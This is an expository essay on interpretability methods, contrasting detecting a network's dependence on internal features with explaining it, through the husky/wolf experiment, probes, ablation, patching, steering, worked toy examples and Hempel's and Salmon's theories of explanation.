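# Explaining versus detecting a neural network's dependence on internal features

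## What separates detecting a dependence from explaining it?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Researchers often remove or alter some feature of the network's internal activity and find that the output changes. They have then detected a dependence, because they know that the output would have been different if the feature had been different, even if they can't say why. Explaining the dependence means saying what the feature contributes to the computation and how the rest of the network turns that contribution into the output.

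A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. It passes numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or codes for the words of a sentence, through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A layer's outputs for a particular input are its activations. A training procedure sets the weights, starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them on examples to improve the network's outputs. This is why developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field. In the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, each layer contains attention heads, which mostly move information from one word to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP),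 which mostly transforms information in place. Both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read.

An intervention changes some of the activations while the network runs. Ablating a component means removing its contribution, for instance by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and patching it means replacing its activation with the one it has on another input. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular computation.

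### The husky and the wolf

An experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) clearly shows the gap between detecting a dependence and explaining it. The researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier on twenty photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran the photographs through the first few layers of Inception, an image network that Google had already trained, and fitted a logistic regression, a very simple classifier, to the resulting activations. On sixty further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, pose or position.

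Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people would notice that a classifier was relying on snow to tell wolves from huskies. They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students, who had each taken at least one graduate machine learning course. Eight answers were right, and the two mistakes were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and twelve suggested, among other theories, that it might be using the snow or the background. The students then saw the same photographs with explanations from LIME, the method introduced in the paper. After that, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, but the shift is large.

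LIME divides a photograph into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, giving the most influence to the copies closest to the original, and displays the patches with the largest weights. In this case, those patches drew the students' attention to the snow.

So the answers depended on the snow, or at least on something that came with it. The experiment doesn't show what the network did with that information internally, and LIME could not have shown it, because the method uses only the input pictures and the output answers. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, criticize this whole family of methods for the same reason. The methods measure how sensitive an output is to parts of the input, but they don't show the internal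 computation.

There are at least two possible explanations for the classifier's reliance on snow. The activations may have carried something like the texture of snow, and the regression may have given that a large weight. Or they may have carried little more than brightness, which the regression added up along the bottom of the frame. The classifier also labeled images with light backgrounds "wolf", and the early layers of image networks tend to respond to simple things such as edges. Both facts favor brightness, but this is guesswork, and Ribeiro and colleagues did not need to settle it for their purposes. A photograph of a wolf in snow at dusk would help to separate the two explanations. The classifier should label it "husky" if it was adding up brightness, but still "wolf" if it was picking up texture that survives in poor light. Someone who knows only that the classifier relies on snow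 cannot predict which label it will give.

### Features inside the network and outside it

In the husky case, "feature" could mean the snow or the activations that responded to it. Interpretability papers use the word both ways, sometimes on the same page. The philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples in a post titled *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* In an influential 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues describe features as "connected by weights", which puts them inside the network, but also describe neurons as "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which puts the features in the photograph.

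*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal pattern that represents something, such as the activation of one neuron or of a particular mixture of neurons. The content is what the pattern tracks, such as snow, a dog's head or the language of a text. Finding out what a network represents (the contents) can require quite different methods from finding out where and in what form it represents them (the vehicles).

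Even researchers who agree to talk about vehicles disagree about what the vehicles are. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space (fixed mixtures of many neurons' activations) and circuit nodes among the things called features. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, as a structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. This definition makes dependence part of what "feature" means, but studies are often trying to find out whether the output depends on a given pattern. The looser usage, in which a feature is either a pattern that tracks a property or the property itself, leaves that question open.

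The distinction between vehicle and content matters because an experiment acts on one or the other. Greying out a patch of snow changes what the network can track in the picture, while setting a direction to zero changes the vehicle and leaves the picture alone. Suppose a researcher zeroes a direction, sees the network's answer change from wolf to husky, and reports that the network relies on snow. The intervention does not justify that step from vehicle to content, because the same direction might track brightness. Williams and colleagues point to a real case of this problem, raised by Harding (2023), who argued that one well-known technique cannot distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from other content correlated with it. The technique erases a property from the activations by repeatedly removing whatever a linear classifier could use to read it.

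The husky experiment has the opposite gap. It worked on the content side, through pictures, and never identified a vehicle at all.

### Present, relied on, explained

We can ask three questions about any property of an input, each harder to answer than the last: whether the activations contain information about it, whether the output depends on that information, and, if so, why.

Presence is the weakest of these. Researchers usually test for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the activations. A successful probe does not show whether the network uses that property. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) describes how one layer can separate two kinds of input while a later layer maps both to the same output. A probe on the earlier layer would succeed, even though the distinction would not affect the output.

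To show that a network depends on a feature, a researcher has to change either the activations or, as with LIME, the input. If the husky classifier depended on the snow, the activations must have contained some trace of it, since the regression used only the activations. But the activations could contain that trace without the classifier depending on it.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) divide claims more finely, into six levels. The first and weakest is that a decoder predicts the feature better with the activations than without them. The second is that a decoder of a stated kind recovers the feature accurately. The third is that the feature's direction itself can be recovered. The fourth is that the network behaves as before when the researcher replaces its activations with a reconstruction. The fifth is causal. Intervening on the feature must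 change behaviour through the pathway the researcher claims, which is slightly more than a dependence alone requires. For the sixth and strongest, an account of the computation in terms of features must predict both the network's internal activity and its output under changes that were not used to construct the account.

The dusk photograph is a test of that last kind. Shi and colleagues warn that a claim at one of their levels does not always imply the claims below it, so passing one test does not guarantee passing the others. For example, a substitute that preserves behaviour may not reproduce the original computation.

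Asking why a network depends on a feature can mean asking how its computation uses the feature, or why training produced a network that uses it that way. Biologists have kept such questions apart at least since 1963, when Niko Tinbergen separated the mechanism behind an animal's behaviour from its development, its evolution and its function. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies his four questions to AI. The question about mechanism becomes what inside the machine causes the behaviour, and the question about development becomes how the machine acquired it through its data, architecture and training methods.

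In the husky example, we can better explain why training produced the dependence on snow than how the classifier used it. Ribeiro and colleagues chose photographs in which snow separated the classes perfectly, and the regression found a rule that tracked the snow. This explanation is incomplete, because the animals differed too, and the choice of photographs alone does not explain why the fitted rule ignored them. How the classifier turned a snowy background into the answer "wolf" remains unknown. Research on larger networks tends to have the opposite imbalance. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), the field has generally put describing the mechanisms that networks have learned ahead of explaining how and why those mechanisms form. Either question can therefore be answered without the other. From here on, the main subject is how the computation uses a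 feature, and training history matters chiefly where it makes that use hard to describe.

### Relevance and role

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinctions in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, drawing on neuroscience, where researchers have been inferring mechanisms from probes and lesions for much longer.

Hu and colleagues begin by distinguishing the information a network represents from the information it uses. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise what they see. Language models can likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. To show that a network uses a piece of information, Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing it and checking whether the later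 computation changes as expected. "Used" in this sense means that something downstream depends on the information, which does not explain how the network uses it.

Detecting a dependence shows that a component is causally relevant, meaning that changing it changes the outcome. Explaining the dependence also requires identifying the component's causal role, which is the operation it performs within the larger computation. For example, when experimenters suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird sings badly for a while and then recovers. The silencing revealed a real dependence, but the recovery rules out the natural reading that the region does something essential to the song. According to Hu and colleagues, sudden silencing disrupts the circuits downstream, so its effect does not isolate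 what the region itself does.

When researchers ablate an attention head in a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. The measured effect then combines the head's own contribution with the response of everything after it. A small effect could mean that the head does little or that the rest of the network compensates well.

Hu and colleagues want researchers to test a component's role by committing to predictions in advance. Researchers would name the operation the component supposedly performs, then work out where and when an intervention should have an effect, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. Interventions are most informative when competing accounts predict different results.

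These two distinctions are the second and third of the paper's five principles. The first principle is to treat the unit of explanation (a neuron, a feature, a circuit, a whole population's activity) as a hypothesis, since finding interesting neurons does not show that the phenomenon is organised neuron by neuron. The fourth is to go beyond the roles of single components and study how those roles depend on one another. For example, when experimenters briefly silence the relevant region in one half of a mouse's brain as it prepares a movement, the preparatory activity is disrupted but quickly recovers. When they silence both halves, it has not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. From this contrast they could infer that either half can maintain the plan and that each can restore the other, which no single silencing would have revealed. The fifth principle is to check what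 stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes, and to revise the choice of unit if the stable pattern is at another level. All five rest on a principle zero, that results depend on how one measures. Activation patching, for instance, can give different results depending on how the researcher corrupts the input and which score they use.

In these terms, detecting a dependence shows that a component is causally relevant, while explaining it also requires knowing the component's role and how it is organised with the others. The paper makes a good case that these are separate achievements, since its finch and mouse examples both show a real dependence that fits more than one mechanism. Its case for using the five principles as a working procedure is weaker, because it is a position paper without new experiments and does not apply all five to any one network. The tests it proposes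 for establishing a role are also awkward, because they are interventions, and each one alone detects only another dependence. A collection of these results becomes an explanation only through the account that predicted them.

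## What do probes, ablations and patches establish?

Interpretability researchers mostly use five methods to find out whether an internal feature matters to a network's output. They train a probe to read the feature from the activations, compute how sensitive the output is to it (saliency), remove it (ablation), replace it with its value on another input (patching), or add to it and watch what changes (steering). Each method produces a number, which researchers then interpret with statements such as "the model represents tense" or "this is the circuit for the task". These statements are often stronger than the method can support.

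### Probes and saliency maps

A probe is a classifier. A researcher trains it on the activations that labelled inputs produce at one place in the network, then tests it on inputs left out of training. If a probe classifies sentences as past or present tense with 95% accuracy, the activations at that place contain information about tense in a form that this kind of classifier can extract.

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander et al., 2021) showed that the gap between containing information and using it is a practical problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained some models on data controlled so that a grammatical property could not help with the task, and others on a reduced sample of the uncontrolled data. The properties were tense and whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural. Probes read these properties about equally well whether or not the task required them.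 Probing performance was also similar when the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, were trained from scratch with the rest of the model. This suggests that the result was not only due to properties already present in the ready-made embeddings that researchers often use.

Ravichander and colleagues also built synthetic datasets in which the probed property was noise, was correlated with another property, partly predicted the right answer, or predicted it completely. A researcher can't tell from a probe's accuracy alone which of these is the case.

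Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested directly whether a network uses a property such as part of speech. They erased the property from the internal representation of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, then passed what was left to the layer that predicts words and measured how the predictions changed. If the network had been using the property, the predictions should get worse. They found that high probing accuracy did not mean that the model used the property to predict words. The method improves on a plain probe because it changes the activations, but it has the problem that Harding raised about erasure. The predictions may get worse because the procedure also erased something correlated with the property.

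A saliency map needs no labels and no second classifier. The researcher computes the gradient of an output score with respect to each input value, which is the rate at which the score changes when that value moves slightly and the others stay fixed. The same calculation works for internal activations. A nonzero gradient shows a real dependence, but only for tiny changes around one particular input. For example, a unit that computes ReLU(2x − 1), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged, has a gradient of 0 at x = 0 because the output stays at 0 when x moves a little. Yet raising x to 1 raises the output to 1. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) warns against the related mistake of concluding that a feature plays the same part on all inputs because the output is sensitive to it on some.

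### Ablation, patching and steering

To measure the effect of an ablation, the researcher records a score, such as the network's accuracy or the probability it gives to the right answer, before and after setting a component to zero or to its average:

ablation effect = score before − score after

A positive effect means that the component was supporting the score. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, treat this as a case of the indirect effect from causal statistics, which compares the score when a component has its natural value with the score when the experimenter replaces that value. They warn that the choice of replacement strongly affects which components look influential. An ablation therefore supports the claim that the score depended on the component for the inputs and replacement used.

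Patching uses two inputs. Suppose a language model reads "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The score is how much more strongly the model favours "Mary" than "John". The researcher also prepares a corrupted prompt, altered so that the model no longer favours "Mary", and copies one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the usual measure of the result:

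recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the clean prompt scores 4, the corrupted prompt 0 and the patched run 3, the recovery is 0.75. Asiaee cuts off values below 0 and above 1, which makes averages easier to handle but hides patches that push the score below the corrupted prompt's or above the clean prompt's. An average recovery also means little unless the researcher reports which prompts and patches it includes. Asiaee makes a similar point about tests that swap a model's internal variables between two inputs. Giving each variable a 10% chance of being swapped makes a much milder test than giving it a 50% chance, and a good score supports a different claim.

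A patch can establish that the difference between a component's activations on two inputs is enough to produce some share of the difference in output. Anything the component does identically on both inputs cancels out.

Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations and recording how the output changes as the multiple grows. If adding a certain direction makes a chatbot refuse more and more requests, the researcher has found a way to control refusal. Joshi and colleagues object to concluding that the model therefore has a "refusal variable" there. The direction may mix several concepts, other directions may work equally well, and steering may exploit a shortcut that the model doesn't normally take. They would want evidence that the direction works on new kinds of input, affects little besides refusal, and combines with other interventions as a real variable should.

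### One ablation result, three roles

The following network is an illustration, made up to be small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and one internal activation, h. Its output is

y = ReLU(x₁ + h − 1)

A researcher knows this formula but not how the network computes h. It might be that h is always 1, a fixed offset that cancels the −1 so that y equals x₁. Or h might copy x₂, in which case y is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Or h might copy x₁, so that x₁ reaches the output twice and the doubled signal exceeds the threshold.

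The researcher gives the network the input (1, 1) and intervenes on h.

| How the network computes h | y on (1, 1) | y with h set to 0 | y with h patched from (0, 1) | y with h patched from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| copy of x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| copy of x₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the ablation effect is 1 − 0 = 1, the gradient of y with respect to h (saliency) is 1, and adding 0.5 to h (steering) raises y to 1.5. These methods correctly detect that y depends on h, but they don't distinguish an offset from a second condition or a second copy. Observing the network's ordinary behaviour doesn't always distinguish them either, since the network gives the same outputs on all four possible inputs whether h is fixed at 1 or copies x₁.

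The two patches do distinguish the three cases, because each takes h from an input that differs from (1, 1) in one place. If the value from (0, 1) changes the output, h must carry information about x₁. A patch from (0, 0) would be less useful, because it turns y to 0 in both of the copying networks. So the researcher has to choose the inputs with the candidate roles in mind. The two patches are also enough only because no other roles are being considered. If h were 1 whenever at least one input was 1, it would give the same results as the fixed offset in every column of the table, and only the patch from (0, 0) would distinguish them.

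The effect of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. If all four inputs are equally common, the average of h is 1 in the first network and 0.5 in the other two. Replacing h with its average instead of zero gives ablation effects of 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Zero ablation makes the first network's fixed offset look essential, while mean ablation makes it look irrelevant. These results are compatible because the output depends on h being present but not on h varying.

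The direction of a patch matters for similar reasons. Suppose h copies x₁, the clean input is (1, 1) and the corrupted input is (0, 1). Moving the corrupted h into the clean run reduces the output to 0. But moving the clean h into the corrupted run doesn't restore it, since x₁ also feeds the output directly and is still 0, giving ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that h didn't matter. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, though they regard this as only one step towards showing that a component is necessary.

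*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) gives a general reason why patching and ablation can disagree. Khemais studies an idealised network that sums its components' contributions and answers according to the sign of the total. Ablating a component removes its whole contribution on the current input, while patching it adds the difference between its contributions on the two inputs. Neither amount limits the size of the other.

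For example, suppose that two components each contribute −½ on one input, for a total of −1, and +1 on another, for a total of 2. Patching either component from the second input into the first brings the total to +½ and flips the answer. Ablating either one leaves −½, so the answer stays the same. Patching alone therefore makes each component look decisive, while ablation alone makes each look dispensable. Ablation does detect the fixed offset in the table, because its contribution is large, but patching can't, because that contribution never varies.

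The result is exact for networks that add contributions in this way. In a real transformer, one component's output also changes what later components compute. The paper's experiments use only small transformers trained on synthetic tasks. I still expect the basic mismatch to carry over, because it comes from what the two operations do to a contribution.

### Damage from the disturbance itself

Ablating a component may lower accuracy even if the network didn't need what the component computed. Ablation disturbs the running total that later layers take as input, and some places in a network may be fragile to any disturbance of that size.

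Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separate these two sources of damage. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combines attention with Mamba, a different mechanism that processes patches of an image in sequence. When the researchers replace a block's output with its average, they add a certain set of numbers to the running total. As a control, they add the same numbers in shuffled order. The shuffled disturbance has the same size and enters at the same place, but it no longer has anything to do with what the block computed. They then calculate

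content effect = accuracy with the shuffled disturbance − accuracy with the real ablation

A positive value means that the real ablation hurts more, so some of the damage comes from losing the block's content.

In the smallest MambaVision model, tested on 50,000 images, ablating a single block reduced accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The content effect, averaged over blocks, had a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points, so the shuffled disturbances did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablations. Ranking these blocks by ablation effect would mostly reflect their position in the network.

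The shuffled control can detect when content matters. In DeiT-Small, an image classifier that uses only attention, real ablations lower accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffled ones. In Swin-T, another attention-only model, the difference is up to 1.0 point. MambaVision differs from these models partly because ablating its blocks does so little damage overall. Relative to that damage, its content effects on accuracy are comparable to Swin-T's.

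Shuffling may cause a new kind of damage by moving large numbers into channels that normally have small ones. Kousar and Zia therefore ran a second control that flips signs at random but leaves every number in its own channel, and the result was similar. The real ablation may also do its damage by removing content and the shuffled one by adding noise, and the two amounts may just happen to match. Even then, the ablation result would be poor evidence that lost content caused the damage, since a meaningless disturbance does as much. The experiments cover only vision models, so they don't show how much of the published ablation damage in language models comes from such disturbance, but researchers could easily run the same controls there.

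### Patching through a dormant path

Features are often spread over many neurons, so researchers may patch only part of an activation. They choose one or more directions in activation space, called a subspace, and replace the part of the activation that lies along those directions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the network may not store the feature in that subspace, even when the patch changes the output exactly as though the feature had changed.

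Patching a direction can change a network's answer through a path that the network wasn't using. This happens when the direction combines one part that varies with the feature but has no effect later in the network with another that can affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching the combined direction transfers the signal from the first part to the second, which changes the answer.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) gives an example in which an activation consists of three numbers and the network's output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the activation is (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B it is (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The first number differs between the inputs but does not affect the output. The second can affect the output but is 0 on both inputs, so the difference in output comes entirely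 from the third.

Now the researcher patches the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from A into B:

1. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0, 1).
2. The part of that difference along v is (1, 1, 0).
3. Adding it to B's activation gives (1, 1, 0).
4. The output is now 1 + 0 = 1, exactly as on input A.

The recovery is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, a perfect score, even though the patch never changed the third number. An ablation would also have missed the mistake, because removing the part of A's activation along v leaves (1, −1, 1) and drops the output from 1 to 0. So the direction passes both tests, although the network's own computation doesn't run through it.

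Although nobody would pick this direction by hand, researchers often use automated searches to find directions, and a search that rewarded large effects could easily favour a mixture. In this example, patching the direction (1, 1, 1)/√3 changes the output by 2, twice as much as patching the third number, which is the true route.

Patching the three numbers one at a time exposes the problem. The first and second have no effect on their own, and the third changes the output from 0 to 1. This test is much harder in a real network, where the researcher would first have to find the dormant part. Makelov and colleagues conclude only that subspace patching needs further evidence to show that the subspace is the one the network relies on. Lamsiyah and colleagues build this requirement into a grading of evidence. For a claim about a feature's role in a mechanism, a targeted intervention with the predicted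 effect counts as moderate evidence, and the stronger grade requires tests of alternative pathways, among other controls.

### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims using Judea Pearl's ladder of causation. Claims on the lowest rung are about association, those on the middle rung are about the effects of interventions, and those on the top rung are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Probing belongs on the lowest rung, and ablation, patching and steering belong on the middle one.

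Refusal is their running example. If a researcher can predict from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request, the researcher may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the chatbot refuses, the researcher may say that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new attempts to trick the model. A claim on the top rung would be that a particular change to the model's activations would have made it refuse a specific prompt with which it wrongly complied.

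To see how well researchers keep to these limits, Joshi and colleagues collected 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared the rung each paper's method could reach with the rung its wording suggested. Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 53.5% were worded above their evidence, mostly by one rung. A typical case was a patching result reported as "the circuit". When they stopped counting claims whose only fault was a conventional verb or the word "the", the share fell to 47.0%.

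I think these figures are rough. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the main coding under human oversight, and when seven models coded the same claims, they agreed only moderately about the wording. Hedging didn't change a claim's rung, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes". The study measures what a hurried reader might take away from a paper, and Joshi and colleagues say it isn't evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

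Using the top rung to mark where explanation begins also raises a problem. In medicine, nobody can give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment, so claims about what would have happened are hard to check. But a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, and, as Asiaee notes, nothing random happens inside the network between the two runs. An ablation on one prompt therefore seems to show what would have happened on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues reply that the researcher must first specify what stays fixed when the activation changes. One of the open questions they list is when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide.

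Their coding scheme also puts words like "computes" and "performs" on the top rung. But in the three-role network, we know what would have happened on (1, 1) if h had been 0, and we still don't know what h does. Knowing what would have happened on one input isn't enough to establish a component's role.

The ladder classifies a claim but does not list what must be true for the evidence to support it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that papers should state these conditions, which economists and statisticians call identification assumptions. It names three for activation patching: the components under study must account for all the causal pathways, the patch must not activate a dormant parallel path, and the score must capture the behaviour of interest. When researchers probe for a concept and then ablate it,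 they assume that the concept sits in a small part of the network, that the ablation removes all of it, and that the change in behaviour reflects that concept and not another.

Sparse autoencoders rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Using them involves further assumptions, one of which is that the dictionary recovers the network's own features rather than just one convenient way of dividing up its activity. Lin and Liu cite later work in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. This makes it unlikely that either autoencoder had found the network's basic units.

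Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers for such assumptions. None had a section devoted to them, six discussed them in part, and four did not state them at all. Five papers treated a performance measure, such as how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions. Three others discussed the measure with caveats but did not separate it from the causal claim. The remaining two did separate them, and both were about how these methods fail. Lin and Liu selected the ten papers deliberately and a single coder assessed them, so the counts illustrate the practice but do not show how common it is.

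A second audit, in which two coders reviewed thirty papers, again found no dedicated assumptions sections. It also found that 19 to 26 papers substituted a performance measure for assumptions, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, which would rarely show whether a paper has an assumptions section, so finding none adds almost nothing to the ten-paper result. The coders also agreed poorly about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

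The case for disclosure doesn't depend much on these counts. According to Lin and Liu, Wang and colleagues published a well-known circuit for the "Mary and John" task in 2023 without stating their assumption that the patches did not activate dormant paths. Makelov and colleagues then showed how that assumption can fail. Writing an assumption down does not make it true, and Lin and Liu concede that a compulsory section could easily turn into boilerplate. But writing it down would at least help researchers see what to test next. For the activation with three numbers, a researcher who had written "this patch does not use a dormant path" would have had good reason to try the numbers one at a time.

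## How do theories of explanation decide what is relevant?

In the network with three possible roles, setting h to zero showed that the output depended on h. A complete description of that run would also include every weight, the order in which the computer did its sums, and the temperature of the chip. Anyone explaining the output has to leave most of this out, so they need a test for what is relevant. Philosophers of science have argued about such tests since the 1940s, usually using examples such as storms, pills and broken windows. Their theories disagree about the test but agree that explaining an outcome means identifying the factors relevant to it, so they can all be called "relevance-based accounts". Philosophers also disagree about whether relevance is enough for an explanation.

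### Hempel's requirement

Carl Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) treats an explanation as an argument. The premises describe particular facts and at least one law of nature, and the conclusion describes the explanandum, the fact that needs explaining.

Hempel's opening example comes from the philosopher John Dewey. While washing up, Dewey took some glass tumblers out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate. Soap bubbles grew out from under the rims, stopped, and then shrank back inside. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped in the tumblers, so the air expanded and pushed the soap film outwards. Then the glass and the air cooled, and the film went back. According to Hempel, the warming is relevant to the bubbles only because the gas laws connect the two; otherwise it would just be an earlier event.

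Hempel also held that any acceptable answer to the question of why an event happened must give good grounds for believing that it happened, either with certainty or with reasonable probability. In a textbook published the following year, he called this the requirement of explanatory relevance. He thought it necessary but not sufficient. For example, measurements can give strong grounds for believing that the electrical resistance of metals rises with temperature without explaining why it does.

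Hempel's requirement that an explanation give reason to expect the outcome is hard to meet when the outcome is rare. Michael Scriven pointed out that syphilis is the only cause of paresis, a brain disease, and argued that a patient's earlier syphilis therefore explains his paresis, even though few people with syphilis develop it. Hempel disagreed, because syphilis alone gives no reason to expect paresis. If syphilis explained paresis, he said, then buying a ticket would explain why a man won the Irish sweepstakes.

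The best-known counterexample is about an outcome we should certainly have expected. In *Statistical Explanation* (1971), Wesley Salmon imagines a man, John Jones, who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills for a year. Every man who regularly takes contraceptive pills avoids pregnancy, so it follows that Jones avoided pregnancy. The argument is valid, its premises are true, and it needs its general premise, which is as lawlike as the ones in Hempel's own examples. But the pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant. Salmon credits Henry Kyburg with a similar case, in which someone casts a dissolving spell on a sample of table salt and the salt then dissolves in water. All table salt dissolves in water, with or without a spell.

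Salmon later summed up the problem by saying that irrelevancies are harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*). An argument can contain far more information than it needs and still be valid. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, see an advantage in this. If someone replaces one law in a Hempelian explanation with several laws that together entail it, the result may be harder to understand but is still an explanation, so complexity alone can't make something unexplainable. But for the same reason, a Hempelian explanation can include irrelevant facts, such as a man's use of birth control pills in an explanation of why he didn't become pregnant.

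Hempel counts a fact as relevant if a law connects it to the outcome in a way that gives us reason to expect the outcome. This criterion doesn't exclude facts that make no difference to the outcome but happen to appear in a true generalisation. It also doesn't capture the direction of explanation. We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, and we can equally derive the pole's height from the length of the shadow, but only the first derivation is an explanation.

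### Statistical relevance

Salmon's remedy was to compare probabilities. Take a class A, such as men, and an outcome B, such as pregnancy. A further property C is statistically relevant to B within A when

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

The left side is the probability of the outcome among members of A that have the property, and the right side is its probability among all members of A. Taking contraceptive pills is relevant to pregnancy among women but not among men, for whom both probabilities are 0.

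To explain an outcome, Salmon divides a class of cases into groups using every relevant property and no irrelevant ones. He calls a group homogeneous if nobody could divide it into subgroups with different probabilities of the outcome without already knowing which members had the outcome. For example, someone estimating how likely John Smith is to be alive in ten years should consider that he is 42, works as a steeplejack, and has advanced lung cancer, but should ignore his eye colour and licence plate number.

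Hempel had proposed a similar rule, roughly that an explanation should use the narrowest class known to make a difference to the probability. Salmon objected that this rule allows the explanation that Jones got over his cold within a week because he took vitamin C. Assuming, as Salmon did, that vitamin C has no effect, nobody can divide the people with colds who took it into narrower groups that recover at different rates. So that class satisfies Hempel's rule, though it is too narrow. Salmon therefore required the broadest homogeneous class, which here is everyone with a cold.

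Another of Salmon's examples in the encyclopedia is explaining why a patient with a streptococcal infection recovered quickly. Suppose penicillin helps unless the strain is resistant, and nothing else affects the chance of a quick recovery. The patients then fall into two groups, those who had penicillin for a non-resistant strain and everyone else. An explanation gives the probability of quick recovery among all the patients, the probability in each group, and the group this patient belongs to.

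None of these probabilities has to be high. If penicillin raised the chance of a quick recovery only from 5% to 20%, it would still be relevant to the recoveries that occurred. Syphilis is relevant to paresis in the same way. Salmon accepted the odd consequence that the same information explains why one patient recovered and why another patient in the same group did not. He thought this was right for fundamentally random processes such as radioactive decay, where nothing distinguishes the atoms that decay in the next hour from those that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one might reply that physics explains only the probability of decay, not the decay of any particular atom.

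A harder problem for Salmon is the barometer. When a barometer suddenly drops, a storm is much more likely, so the drop is statistically relevant to the storm. But it doesn't explain the storm. Salmon's answer uses a relation called screening off, which he took from Hans Reichenbach. Property D screens off property C from outcome B, within class A, when

P(B | A and C and D) = P(B | A and D) ≠ P(B | A and C)

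In words, once we know about D, learning about C tells us nothing more about B.

In an invented example, atmospheric pressure falls across the region on 200 of 1,000 days, and 160 of those 200 days (80%) are stormy. Of the other 800 days, 40 (5%) are stormy. The barometer drops on 180 of the 200 low-pressure days, and 144 of those 180 are stormy. It also malfunctions and drops on 20 of the other 800 days, and 1 of those 20 is stormy.

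- The chance of a storm on any day is 200/1,000, or 20%.
- When the barometer drops, it is 145/200, or 72.5%.
- When the regional pressure falls, it is 160/200, or 80%.
- When both happen, it is 144/180, which is also 80%.

The fall in pressure screens off the barometer reading from the storm, because adding the reading leaves the probability of a storm at 80%. The reverse isn't true, because adding the fall in pressure to the reading raises the probability from 72.5% to 80%. When one property screens off another but not vice versa, Salmon discards the one that is screened off. The barometer reading carries less information because it can be wrong. Salmon mentions that the barometer may be faulty, the house may be sealed, or graduate students may be playing a joke on him.

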